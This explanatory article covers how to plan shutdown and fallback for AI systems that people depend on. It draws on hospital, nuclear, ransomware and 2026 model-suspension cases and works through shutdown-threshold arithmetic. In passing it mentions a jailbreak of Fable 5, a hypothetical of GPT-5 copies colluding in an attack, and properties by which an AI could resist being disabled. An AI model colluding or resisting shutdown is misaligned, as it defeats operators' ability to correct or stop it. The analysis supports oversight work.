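# Designing shutdown and fallback for AI systems whose switch-off causes harm

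## What does it mean that an AI system cannot simply be switched off?

Some AI systems do work that people depend on, so stopping them does harm even when there is good reason to stop them. In shutdown and fallback design, an organisation decides in advance how it will take an AI system out of service, what will do the work in the meantime, and how much of the work must continue. Engineers have long dealt with versions of this problem in nuclear reactors, hospital equipment and power grids. For AI, the literature is young and consists largely of proposals. People who say that a system "cannot simply be switched off" usually mean that the consequences could be worse than the fault, or at least bad enough to make everyone hesitate. They usually accept that somebody can cut the power or revoke the system's access.

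In a hypothetical hospital, bedside monitors sound hundreds of alarms an hour, most of which need no response. An AI system screens them and sends only the urgent ones to the nurses' phones, so the hospital has come to schedule only enough night nurses to handle those. One night, the security team discovers that an intruder has broken into the system and can suppress alarms. Nobody can tell whether the intruder has suppressed any. If the hospital leaves the system running, nurses may not be alerted when a patient deteriorates. If it switches the system off, nurses will receive every alarm and may miss the urgent ones among the many that need no response.

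The hospital is the *operator*, the organisation that runs an AI system in its own service. The *developer* is the company that builds the model and often hosts it. The screening software has become a *compromised system*, one that the operator can no longer trust because of an attack, stolen access, corrupted training, a faulty update or unintended goals. *Shutdown* means stopping a system's operation or removing its access and authority, wholly or in part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) advises developers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to provide graded interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to stopping it altogether.

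Much of the screening system's work, such as its weekly statistics on false alarms, can wait until morning. The *essential function* is the part of a service whose loss causes serious harm within a stated time. On this ward, it is getting alarms about life-threatening conditions to a nurse. The *minimum service level* is the lowest volume, speed and accuracy at which that function still counts as performed; the hospital might require every such alarm to reach a nurse within two minutes. The *maximum tolerable interruption* is the longest time the function may stay below that level, perhaps ten minutes. The *fallback* is whatever performs the function after shutdown, whether another model, simpler software, or nurses walking the ward. A hospital that has planned for this can switch to a *degraded mode*, in which the service does less or works more slowly but keeps its essential function.

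The security team also has to act on incomplete evidence. The *shutdown threshold* is the probability of compromise above which shutting down does less expected harm than continuing. A hospital with a good fallback has a lower threshold, because shutting down on a false alarm does less harm there.

A milder real case shows what a partial shutdown can look like. In early 2025, US authorities warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, an ordinary bedside monitor and not an AI product. According to *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a hidden route into the monitor's built-in software could let outsiders run their own code on it and change its configuration, at some risk to patients. If a monitor did not rely on remote monitoring, the Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*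 told staff to unplug the network cable, turn off the wireless connection and keep using the device at the bedside. If it did rely on remote monitoring, staff were to unplug the device and stop using it. This was a precaution, as the FDA knew of no related injuries or deaths, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*. The two instructions differed because of a design choice made long before the warning, which was whether the monitor could work on its own and so had a degraded mode. An AI model that runs on a developer's servers is like the monitor that relies on the network, and has no degraded mode unless the operator keeps something simpler on site.

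### Three ways that switching off does harm

The most obvious harm is that the service stops. This harm grows faster the more demand exceeds what the fallback can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that the ward produces 600 alarms an hour and that nurses can check 200 an hour without the screening. The queue grows by 400 alarms an hour. If nurses check alarms in order of arrival, one that arrives *t* minutes after shutdown waits about 2*t* minutes. The ward therefore misses the two-minute standard after one minute, and an alarm that arrives after half an hour waits an hour. In practice, nurses would go first to the patients who worry them, which helps a good deal. But the delay keeps growing as long as demand exceeds capacity, and the backlog remains for a while after the service returns.

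Shutdown can also leave an action half done. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper on how to run agents safely, gives the example of an agent that is scheduling a meeting of five people and stops after two invitations. On the ward, the screening system might mute a monitor while a nurse changes a sensor, then shut down before unmuting it. The harm may be close to nothing at the moment of shutdown, but it grows as other people act as if the task were finished, and it stops growing only when someone notices. Halting the agent faster does not help, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute asks whoever controls the agent's environment to reverse its effects where necessary, as well as to halt it. Some effects, such as a dose already given, are irreversible.

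The third harm arises when the AI was itself a defence. Banks use software to spot fraudulent payments, and companies use it to spot intruders in their networks. Switching off such a system has no visible effect, but the chance that an attack gets through grows the longer it stays off. If attacks that only this system would have stopped arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of at least one in $t$ hours is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. At an average of one attack every ten hours, the probability is about 10 percent in the first hour and 91 percent over a day. Assuming a constant rate probably understates the risk, because an intruder who broke into the defence may have wanted the operator to switch it off, and may have an attack ready.

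One outage can cause all three kinds of harm at once, though they develop at different speeds. An operator who watches only the queue could conclude that the first hour went well while a monitor is still muted. Most of the evidence on how much damage sudden outages have done comes from services other than AI.

### When "off" is not a safe state

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A printing press is in a safe state when it is stopped, but a nuclear reactor that has just stopped does not yet have one.

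Operators shut a reactor down by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. But the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat can be up to about 6 percent of the reactor's licensed power, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014); other common estimates are slightly higher. For a reactor licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, 6 percent is 180 megawatts. The heat drops quickly, but cooling is crucial for the first few days and remains necessary, at lower levels, for years.

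How long can the cooling stop? Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives a formula that plant staff can use to measure the heat: they stop the heat removal, time the rise in the coolant's temperature, and calculate

$$\dot{Q} = m\,c_p\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta t}$$

where $\dot{Q}$ is the decay heat, $m$ the mass of coolant, $c_p$ its specific heat (the energy needed to warm a unit of mass by one degree), and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature over the time $\Delta t$. Turned round, the same equation gives something close to a maximum tolerable interruption. If the coolant may warm by at most $\Delta T$, the cooling may stop for $\Delta t = m\,c_p\,\Delta T/\dot{Q}$, as long as the water only warms and does not boil. When the decay heat has fallen from 6 percent of licensed power to 1 percent, the same margin lasts six times as long.

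The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 followed a successful shutdown. Units 1, 2 and 3 stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. The earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the backup diesel generators started as designed. Then the tsunami flooded the generators' electrical switchgear, and the valves and pumps needed to remove the decay heat lost power. The reactors at nearby Fukushima Daini also shut down automatically but kept sufficient cooling. Daiichi lost both its main and backup power to one natural disaster, which is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or attack disables both the main system and its fallback.

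A smaller detail of those reactors may be more useful to a designer of AI systems. Units 2 and 3 had a steam-driven pump that could supply cooling water without mains power. If the pump's battery supply failed, a control circuit closed its valves. This was meant to prevent a leak if a pipe had broken, but it also cut off the water needed to prevent overheating, and one of the valves could not reopen without mains power. The National Research Council notes that similar logic affected the valves of a different cooling system, at Unit 1, during the accident. Calling a design "fail safe" therefore means little without specifying which danger the safe position protects against.

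That lesson carries over to AI directly. If the hospital's screening system stops working, having the network pass every alarm to the nurses looks clearly better than passing none. A bank that loses its fraud detection has a harder choice, because approving all payments lets thieves through and blocking all payments leaves customers unable to buy food. The comparison with a reactor fails for decay heat, because a reactor's need for cooling shrinks along a curve that engineers can calculate in advance, while a hospital's patients keep producing alarms at much the same rate. The operator of a cooled reactor therefore has an easier problem as time passes, but the operator of an AI service mostly has a harder one.

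### One disconnection, or a withdrawal from everyone

A hospital that disconnects only its own copy of the screening system can call in extra staff or send patients to a neighbour whose systems still work. But if the fault is in the model itself, the developer may withdraw it from every operator, perhaps within minutes. The neighbouring hospital then loses its screening on the same night, and both hospitals call the same agency for nurses. A fallback that looked adequate for one operator may depend on help that is unavailable when all of them need it at once.

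The hospital can count its patients and nurses but cannot inspect the model, while the developer may have strong evidence of a fault but little idea which customers are using the model for something that people's lives depend on. Leaving every operator to decide for itself is also dangerous, because a shared flaw exposes all of them together. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* on the Contec monitors warned that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable devices on a shared network at the same time. The risk is much more concentrated when thousands of organisations reach one model through its developer's servers, and a fallback that calls the same model fails too.

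People other than the operator and the developer can also switch off an AI system. OpenAI includes the company whose data centre or chips run the system, and suggests that society should want several parties to be able to stop an agent during an incident. This makes a dangerous system easier to stop, but it also means that more people can stop an essential service without knowing what depends on it.

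### Where the idea comes from

An early account of the problem in AI safety came from Oliver Sourbut, after officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked him whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He listed six properties that make any system hard to unplug. *Rapidity* means that a system gains power faster than people can react. *Imperceptibility* means that people do not notice the gain, or the resulting harm, until late. *Robustness* means redundancy. Software engineers try to remove every single point of failure from a service, which also leaves it without a single plug to pull. *Defence* covers any means by which a system, or people acting for it, could resist an attempt to disable it. *Expansionism* is copying and growth, which are easy for software. The sixth property is *dependence*. Sourbut did not claim that the list was complete,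 and he thought that enough of any one property could make a system very hard to stop.

The hospital case is an example of dependence. Sourbut compared it to banks that people call "too big to fail" because their failure would do too much damage to others. When other things of value come to rely on a system, removing it damages them. A well-informed person might decide against a shutdown because of that harm. Shutdown also creates opponents, because each thing it would damage (a job, a treatment, a comfort) belongs to somebody who has a reason to resist. Sourbut therefore asked who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. Agreement is difficult even when the danger is fairly clear, as with climate change and energy production, and he expected it to be harder when the danger is ambiguous, as with AI.

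He also pointed out that developers competing for market share have an incentive to make customers dependent. Of the six properties, he expected the damage to dependants to cause the most immediate trouble, and he thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic reliance. That guess has not been tested in anything like a real emergency. He suggested avoiding reliance on capable but unproven systems, or else planning how to relieve the harm when shutdown becomes necessary.

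OpenAI also worried in its white paper that developers and users might lose the ability to shut down an agent because no viable fallback exists, much as nobody can shut down the global banking system or the electric grid without very serious consequences. It left open how likely this is, and noted that it could happen without anyone intending it.

Aaron Scher's blog post *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI Systems* (2024) proposes regulations for "safe fallback", in which a developer shuts down a dangerous AI and temporarily switches its users to a weaker and safer one. Scher argues that the market will probably prepare too little for shutdown, because society would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe while the developer and its customers collect most of the profit from keeping the system running. Regulators should therefore make developers pay in advance to build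 and test fallbacks, just as hospitals must have backup power. According to Scher, the two main differences from backup power are that people might trigger the AI fallback on purpose and that it is not obvious what the fallback should be.

In his worked example, GPT-5, then still a future model, monitors a company for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch an attack. It sends a fallback notice to every customer that uses the model for cyberdefence, immediately routes their requests to the older GPT-4, and rewrites the prompts to suit that model. The company puts human security experts on call to supplement the weaker model, and OpenAI makes its own detection of misuse more sensitive. GPT-5 returns to service once OpenAI has stopped the threat, analysed it and made its fixes. Everyone involved has worked out and tested these steps beforehand.

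The example addresses the hardest of the three harms, the vanishing defence, by never leaving the customer undefended. It assumes that GPT-4 is good enough for the job and free of whatever went wrong with GPT-5. Scher himself questioned the second assumption, because a prompt that an attacker has used to defeat the newer model's safeguards may also work on the older model. He also asked, but did not answer, how long each kind of service could be down, since a few seconds might be catastrophic for a self-driving car and trivial elsewhere. Services that cannot be interrupted even briefly would probably need idle chips with the fallback model already loaded.

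He was responding partly to an incident a few weeks earlier, when GPT-4 began producing nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. He found that tolerable for start-ups but unacceptable for critical services. He said he had thought about the proposal for only about 15 hours, called the ideas "unconfident", and did not know how they compared with other priorities in AI governance. He also wondered whether AI would be in wide use at the time of greatest danger, and he thought the scheme would do less about models already running on servers that nobody responsible controls.

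Scher's doubt about scale is the most awkward for an operator. Falling back by one model generation may do a service little harm. But if developers have been building potentially untrustworthy models for five years, the last model that anyone fully trusts could be many generations old and far too weak for work that now depends on its successors. Scher suggested narrow AI systems or non-AI software as possible alternatives, and left the choice to later research.

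## How much harm has sudden loss of service done?

In June 2026, all customers lost two of the most capable AI models within about a day, and the published accounts describe inconvenience and some lost money. The deaths that researchers have measured resulted from hospitals losing their ordinary computer systems to *ransomware*, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. Neither case quite matches the sudden loss of an AI that people depend on, because the AI models were too new for many people to depend on them and the hospitals lost far more than an AI.

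### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for everyone.

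The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had asked for a partial shutdown, but the developer could carry out only a total one. As with the hospital monitors' ability to work without a network, the options on the day depended on what somebody had built earlier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A developer can check a list of a hundred organisations much more easily than the nationality of every member of the public, which may be partly why Mythos 5 came back first.

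The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave Anthropic no specifics. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, most customers spent the suspension using a fallback with the same ability that led to the shutdown. That did little harm if the ability was as routine as Anthropic claimed, but if it was dangerous, moving customers to Opus 4.8 did not remove the danger.

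The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Anthropic added a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This degraded mode applies to one request at a time and is much less disruptive than a suspension.

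### What the suspension disrupted

Every other Anthropic model stayed available throughout. According to the company's notice to software developers, as relayed in am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions would open on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, so someone starting work on Saturday morning got an older model. Sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error, and requests to it from other companies' software would fail. Harm from half-finished actions was probably most likely in tasks interrupted on Friday evening, but none of these accounts gives the number of such tasks.

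Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had more to do. The National Law Review advised them to look for it in internal tools, automated agents and code-management systems, and to check whether any system adopted the latest model automatically, which could leave a company using Fable 5 without having chosen it. Switching to Opus 4.8 was not always simple either, because a company might first have to check the new model against its validation procedures, its promises to customers and the rules of its industry. A regulated business may therefore be unable to use a fallback as soon as it is technically available.

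Cosmic sells AI agents that work on websites at scheduled intervals. Its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that it automatically moved agents to Opus 4.8, where they stayed after Fable 5 returned unless customers changed them back. Cosmic recommended the older model for most work. If an agent's run fails, the system logs the failure and skips that cycle while the website keeps running. This is company advertising, so it may leave out whatever went badly, but the account is plausible because updating a web page can usually wait.

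Some of the disruption was financial. Many people had bought or upgraded subscriptions to try the new model. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who had paid between 9 and 14 June, but that some American users had received nothing. Users in the European Union did better because they had a 14-day right to cancel digital services. Business customers had little prospect of compensation for their losses. A legal article on Mondaq pointed out that Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for a suspension that the law requires.

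The same article gives an example of how the harm might have grown with time. An accountancy practice uses an AI agent to enter new clients' details, run compliance checks and send out terms. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Eighteen days without it would matter, at least if the practice had no other model and its staff no longer knew the steps.

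Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was withdrawn. Hardly anyone could have reorganised their staff around it, and most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that is the number who could use it, not the number who depended on it. The case is good evidence of how fast a developer can withdraw a model and how well a recent predecessor can replace it, but weak evidence of the harm from withdrawing a model after two years, when the predecessor is no longer available and the people who once did the work have moved on.

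The Mythos 5 partners are a partial exception. They were using the model to defend computer systems, so the suspension removed a defence for two weeks. Neither Anthropic nor Bove reported a successful attack resulting from it. That is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who got in during that time may not have been found by the time access returned.

A better test of dependence would be an organisation that has used a model for a long time and has to phase it out. The US Department of Defense may be one. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove, and Anthropic sued the government over the label, according to VTC News. The designation alone doesn't measure harm, so researchers would need to know which tasks the department had given to Claude, how long each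 took to move, and which ones staff kept on Claude because no alternative was good enough. With months of warning, an organisation can avoid a sudden gap in service, but it has to pay for retraining, testing and running two systems at once.

### What happened when programmers lost ChatGPT

Most interruptions to AI services are shorter and less dramatic than those ordered by a government. In 2024, for example, GPT-4 produced nonsense for seven hours. The length of an outage is easy to record but a poor measure of harm, because people may postpone their work, do it another way or not notice. Economists have come closer to measuring the harm by studying a ban.

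In 2023 Italy's ban on ChatGPT suddenly cut off users there while people in neighbouring countries kept access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and publish code. The researchers recorded whether each user published a *release* each day. A release is a packaged version of a program, ready for others to use. They compared the change among Italian users with the change among users elsewhere, which removes any effect that affected everyone on the same day. Releases fell in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Among users who belonged to an organisation, the total number of actions on the site did not change systematically. So people may have kept working at the usual rate but finished slightly less for a couple of days.

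*Beyond Code* (2025), which also studied GitHub users under a national ban on ChatGPT, found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Intermediate and advanced users showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that novices had relied too heavily on the tool or lacked the expertise to manage without it.

The two results are compatible, because an average over everyone can hide a large loss among beginners. They also measure different things, and code on GitHub is a rough measure of useful work. Some people presumably got round the ban, which would make the true effect of losing ChatGPT larger than the estimates. The programmers were also using the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered questions and suggested code. People who now hand whole tasks to an agent could lose much more. The difference between novices and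 experts is probably the most useful finding for an operator, since an organisation that hires only beginners because the AI makes up for their inexperience has also weakened its fallback.

### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

The evidence of serious harm is much stronger for hospitals. Clinicians rely on computers for medical records, scans, drug dispensing and patient monitoring, and ransomware can take away several of these at once. In 2019 an attack locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days, during which staff could not monitor fetal heartbeats. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a lawsuit alleged that the lack of monitoring led to a baby's death, and that the doctor would otherwise have performed a caesarean section. Such a claim is very hard to establish for a single patient, but researchers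 can at least check whether more patients died than expected among thousands.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied ransomware attacks on hospitals using claims data from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The method is clearest in an earlier working paper by the same researchers (McGlave et al.), which identified 74 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021, affecting 163 hospitals. For each attack, they compared patients who were in the hospital on the day the hospital discovered the attack with patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stays had already ended.

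That comparison is unfair on its own. Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. The researchers therefore made the same comparison, on the same dates, at hospitals in the same state that no one had attacked, and subtracted one difference from the other:

$$\text{effect} = (D_{\text{still in}}^{\text{attacked}} - D_{\text{left}}^{\text{attacked}}) - (D_{\text{still in}}^{\text{other}} - D_{\text{left}}^{\text{other}})$$

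Here $D$ is the share of each group who died in hospital. If patients who are still in hospital are sicker by the same amount everywhere, the subtraction cancels that difference and leaves the effect of the attack. The full model also adjusts for age, sex, race, chronic illnesses, intensive care and several other characteristics. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a different comparison group, hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

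The method depends on the timing of attacks being unrelated to how patients are doing. This assumption seems reasonable, since hospitals do not know when criminals will attack. The researchers also found that a hospital's patient numbers and death rate in one week did not predict an attack in the next.

Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, the attack raised the share who died there by 1.27 percentage points (standard error 0.44) compared with unattacked hospitals and by 1.40 points (standard error 0.45) compared with hospitals attacked later, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. That is about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the attacks probably killed people, but the number could be much smaller or larger than 13 per 1,000.

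The abstract reports the same result as a rise of 34 to 38 percent, a figure that reached a wider audience through Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The percentage is the extra deaths divided by the average death rate in the whole sample, about 3.7 percent. But patients who were still in hospital were more likely to die in any case. At the unattacked hospitals, their death rate was 2.8 points higher than that of patients who had already left, before any adjustment for their condition. The rise would be smaller than 34 percent if compared with their own expected death rate, so the absolute figure is safer to quote.

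### How far to trust the estimate

The result holds up in most of the researchers' checks. Without adjustment for patients' characteristics, the estimate is 1.18 points instead of 1.27. When they leave out two very large attacks, each of which hit several hospitals at once, the estimate is 1.15 points. But the standard error rises to 0.60, and the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

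The working paper's estimates were lower, at 0.77 points for the first comparison (p = 0.07) and 1.2 points for the second. A change this large between versions shows that the estimates are sensitive to the researchers' choices. The working paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice. Deaths in hospital would then rise while deaths over the longer period stayed about the same. The longer measure may also be too noisy to show an effect of this size. I don't think the study shows which explanation is right, and the answer greatly affects how many years of life the attacks took.

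Other results in the working paper suggest that the effect is real. In the 31 attacks for which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points. Many of the other attacks caused little or no disruption, so the average over all 74 probably understates the harm when a hospital loses its systems. The rise among Black patients was about 2.2 points. Patients admitted during the first week of an attack saw a smaller rise than those already in hospital, about half a point, but hospitals may have been choosing whom to admit by then.

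McGlave and colleagues also found that the hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week, took in 26 percent fewer by ambulance, and earned 44 percent less from outpatient scans and other imaging. Volumes returned to normal within two to three weeks. Nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers found no significant rise in deaths there. Turning ambulances away is a sensible way to reduce demand when capacity falls, but it doesn't help patients who have already been admitted.

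Evidence from outside this study is broader but weaker. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware scored about 7 points higher on a standardised mortality index in 2017. This is only an association, and the affected hospitals may already have been doing worse before the attack. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with Reddit posts. They collected 316 harms or risks to patients, of which 184 came from Reddit and rely on the posters' own accounts. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers did not calculate an overall effect. The review includes the 2024 attack on the British pathology provider Synnovis, which reportedly led to 170 incidents of patient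 harm and one confirmed death.

The review is more useful on which patients are at risk. Some, such as those with a stroke or major trauma, can wait only minutes or hours for care. Others, including people with cancer or diabetes, are in danger because their treatment depends on digital systems and their condition can worsen quickly. A hospital may therefore need to set a separate maximum tolerable interruption for each group. The Reddit posts include reports of ward alarms failing, which is close to the hypothetical hospital's problem, although no AI was screening those alarms.

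### Why the hospital results are not evidence about AI

A ransomware attack can disable a hospital's records, scans, telephones and drug systems all at once, whereas shutting down an AI system usually leaves them working. The figure of 13 deaths per 1,000 therefore does not apply to the loss of an AI that screens alarms. For most uses of AI in hospitals today, the death rate from losing the system is probably much lower.

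It could also be higher in some future hospital. McGlave and colleagues found that the number of clinicians providing services did not change noticeably during an attack. Many of those doctors and nurses could work on paper. The hypothetical hospital has a smaller night shift, so it lacks that reserve of staff. Neighbouring hospitals could also help the ones in the study, but they may be unable to help when a developer withdraws a model from everyone.

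The pattern of harm carries over to AI systems more than its size does. People already in the middle of treatment fared worst, the service took weeks to recover, and results for some patients were much worse than the average across all attacks. An operator of an AI system has good reason to look for the same things.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | ChatGPT ban in Italy, 2023 | Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 |
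|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | None for customers | Little or none | None |
| **Duration** | 18 days until the order ended; about 14 for some Mythos 5 users | Several weeks | Two to three weeks until patient numbers recovered |
| **Substitute** | Older Claude models, available at once | Programmers' own skills and other tools | Paper records, and neighbouring hospitals for new patients |
| **Harm** | Failed sessions and requests, and refund disputes; the accounts give no estimate of the total | Fewer code releases for about two business days | 1.27 to 1.40 points more deaths in hospital among Medicare patients already admitted |

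The harm more likely differed because of what was at stake and how good the substitute was. A lack of warning cannot explain the difference, since none of these groups had much warning. A programmer can publish code two days late, and an older Claude model can do most of what Fable 5 did, but paper is a poor substitute for a monitor when a patient is deteriorating. Three cases that differ in so many ways cannot show how much each factor contributed.

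Researchers could measure the harm from losing an AI system much as they measured the harm from ransomware. When a developer's model fails, it fails for all its customers at a time unrelated to how ill their patients are, and the hospital study depended on that kind of timing. Researchers could compare patients at hospitals that use the model with those at hospitals that do not, before and during each outage. They would need a record of which hospitals use which model, for which tasks, and what staff did while it was down.

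## When should a compromised system be shut down, and why do operators wait?

An operator has to weigh the harm from an outage against the harm that a compromised system does if it stays on, usually before anyone knows whether the system is compromised. A short calculation shows how much suspicion is enough to justify a shutdown, and why an operator acting sensibly in its own interest may wait much longer than everyone else would want.

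### The shutdown threshold

Take a hypothetical bank that uses an AI system to approve payments. Its security team suspects that a faulty update has let criminals control some of the approvals. If the team is right and the bank leaves the system on, the criminals will steal money from customers and other banks, doing total harm $H$. If the bank shuts the system down, wages and bills go unpaid for a few days, doing harm $S$ whether or not the team was right. Call the probability of compromise $p$. Continuing does expected harm of $pH$, because the larger harm happens only if the system is compromised, while shutting down does harm $S$ for certain. The bank should therefore shut down when

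$$pH > S, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{S}{H}.$$

The ratio $S/H$ is the shutdown threshold. If $H$ is 500 million dollars and $S$ is 50 million, the threshold is 10 percent. If the bank keeps an older, rule-based program ready to approve most ordinary payments, and this reduces the harm of a shutdown to 10 million dollars, the threshold falls to 2 percent. The bank can then act on a much weaker suspicion, even though a compromise is just as likely and just as harmful as before.

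$H$ should include only harm that the bank can still prevent. If a shutdown would prevent only a fraction $e$ of the harm, the threshold becomes $S/(eH)$. When half the damage can no longer be prevented, the threshold therefore doubles, to 20 percent without the older program. An operator that delays can therefore have a weaker case for shutting down than it had at the start. If $S$ is larger than $H$, the threshold is above 100 percent, and the bank should keep the system running even if it knows the system is compromised. A hospital could be in that position if it had no other way to send alarms to nurses and the intruder could suppress only a few of them.

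### When somebody else bears the harm

The calculation so far counts harm to everyone, but the bank may count only harm to itself. Suppose it bears all of $S$, because it must compensate customers for late payments, but only a fifth of $H$, because most of the stolen money belongs to people it does not have to repay. Continuing with a compromised system then costs the bank 100 million dollars instead of 500 million. It waits to shut the system down until the probability of compromise passes 50 percent, or 10 percent if it has the older program.

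More generally, if an operator bears a share $a$ of the harm from shutdown and a share $b$ of the harm from continuing, its private threshold is

$$\frac{aS}{bH} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{S}{H}.$$

The operator's threshold depends only on the ratio of the two shares. An operator that bore 1 percent of each harm would choose the same threshold as society, but it might not try hard to find out whether anything was wrong.

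The ratio can also go the other way. If the law makes the bank refund every stolen payment but not compensate customers whose wages arrive late, the bank might bear all of $H$ and a fifth of $S$. Its threshold would then be 2 percent, and it would shut down if it saw a 5 percent chance that the system was compromised, doing 50 million dollars of harm to avoid an expected 25 million. A developer can be in a similar position if a dangerous model would ruin its reputation but its contracts excuse it from paying for its customers' lost business.

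| Who bears the harm | Threshold without the fallback | Threshold with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10% | 2% |
| Operator with all of $S$ and a fifth of $H$ | 50% | 10% |
| Operator with a fifth of $S$ and all of $H$ | 2% | 0.4% |

Insurance, liability and penalties can all change these shares.

### How much one alarm should change

Suppose the bank's security team puts the probability of compromise at 5 percent, then runs a detector. The detector raises an alarm for 90 percent of compromised systems and, mistakenly, for 5 percent of sound ones. It raises an alarm. Out of 10,000 such cases, 500 systems would be compromised and 450 of them would set off the detector. Of the 9,500 sound systems, 475 would set it off too. The probability of compromise after the alarm is therefore

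$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.49.$$

A detector that catches nine in ten compromises still raises slightly more false alarms than true ones here, because uncompromised systems are much more common than compromised ones.

At 49 percent, society would want the system off with or without a fallback. Without one, the bank would leave the system on if it bears all of $S$ and a fifth of $H$, because it expects to lose about 48.6 million dollars by continuing and 50 million by shutting down. Society as a whole expects to lose 243 million by continuing and 50 million by shutting down. With the older program ready, the bank's threshold is 10 percent, so it shuts the system down. The bank's two expected losses are so close because the numbers are invented, but a cheaper shutdown will always lead a reluctant operator to act sooner.

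The disagreement remains even with the fallback. With the older program available, society's threshold for shutdown is 2 percent, lower than the 5 percent chance of compromise that the team estimated before it ran the detector. The bank should have immediately moved payments to the older program or at least tested the system, but it had no self-interested reason to move the payments.

The bank also has too little reason to pay for the fallback. Each time such an alarm sounds, having the older program to fall back on lowers the bank's expected loss by about 39 million dollars and everyone's by about 233 million. Scher's claim that the market will prepare too little for shutdown rests on this kind of gap between the operator's benefit and everyone's.

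### The value and the cost of waiting

Operators do not always wait out of self-interest; more evidence can prevent a needless shutdown. If the detector had raised no alarm, the probability of compromise would have dropped from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the bank could have kept the system on even by society's stricter standard.

Suppose that a further test would settle the question in an hour, and that a compromised system does harm $h$ during that hour. Shutting down now costs $S$. Waiting costs $p(h + S)$, because the bank suffers the extra hour and the shutdown only if the test finds a compromise. Waiting is better when

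$$h < S\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At 49 percent, the hour can do up to about $53 million of harm without a fallback, but only about $10.6 million with one. If the criminals steal $50 million an hour, society can justify waiting about an hour without the fallback and about 13 minutes with it. A bank that bears a fifth of the theft would be willing to wait five times as long.

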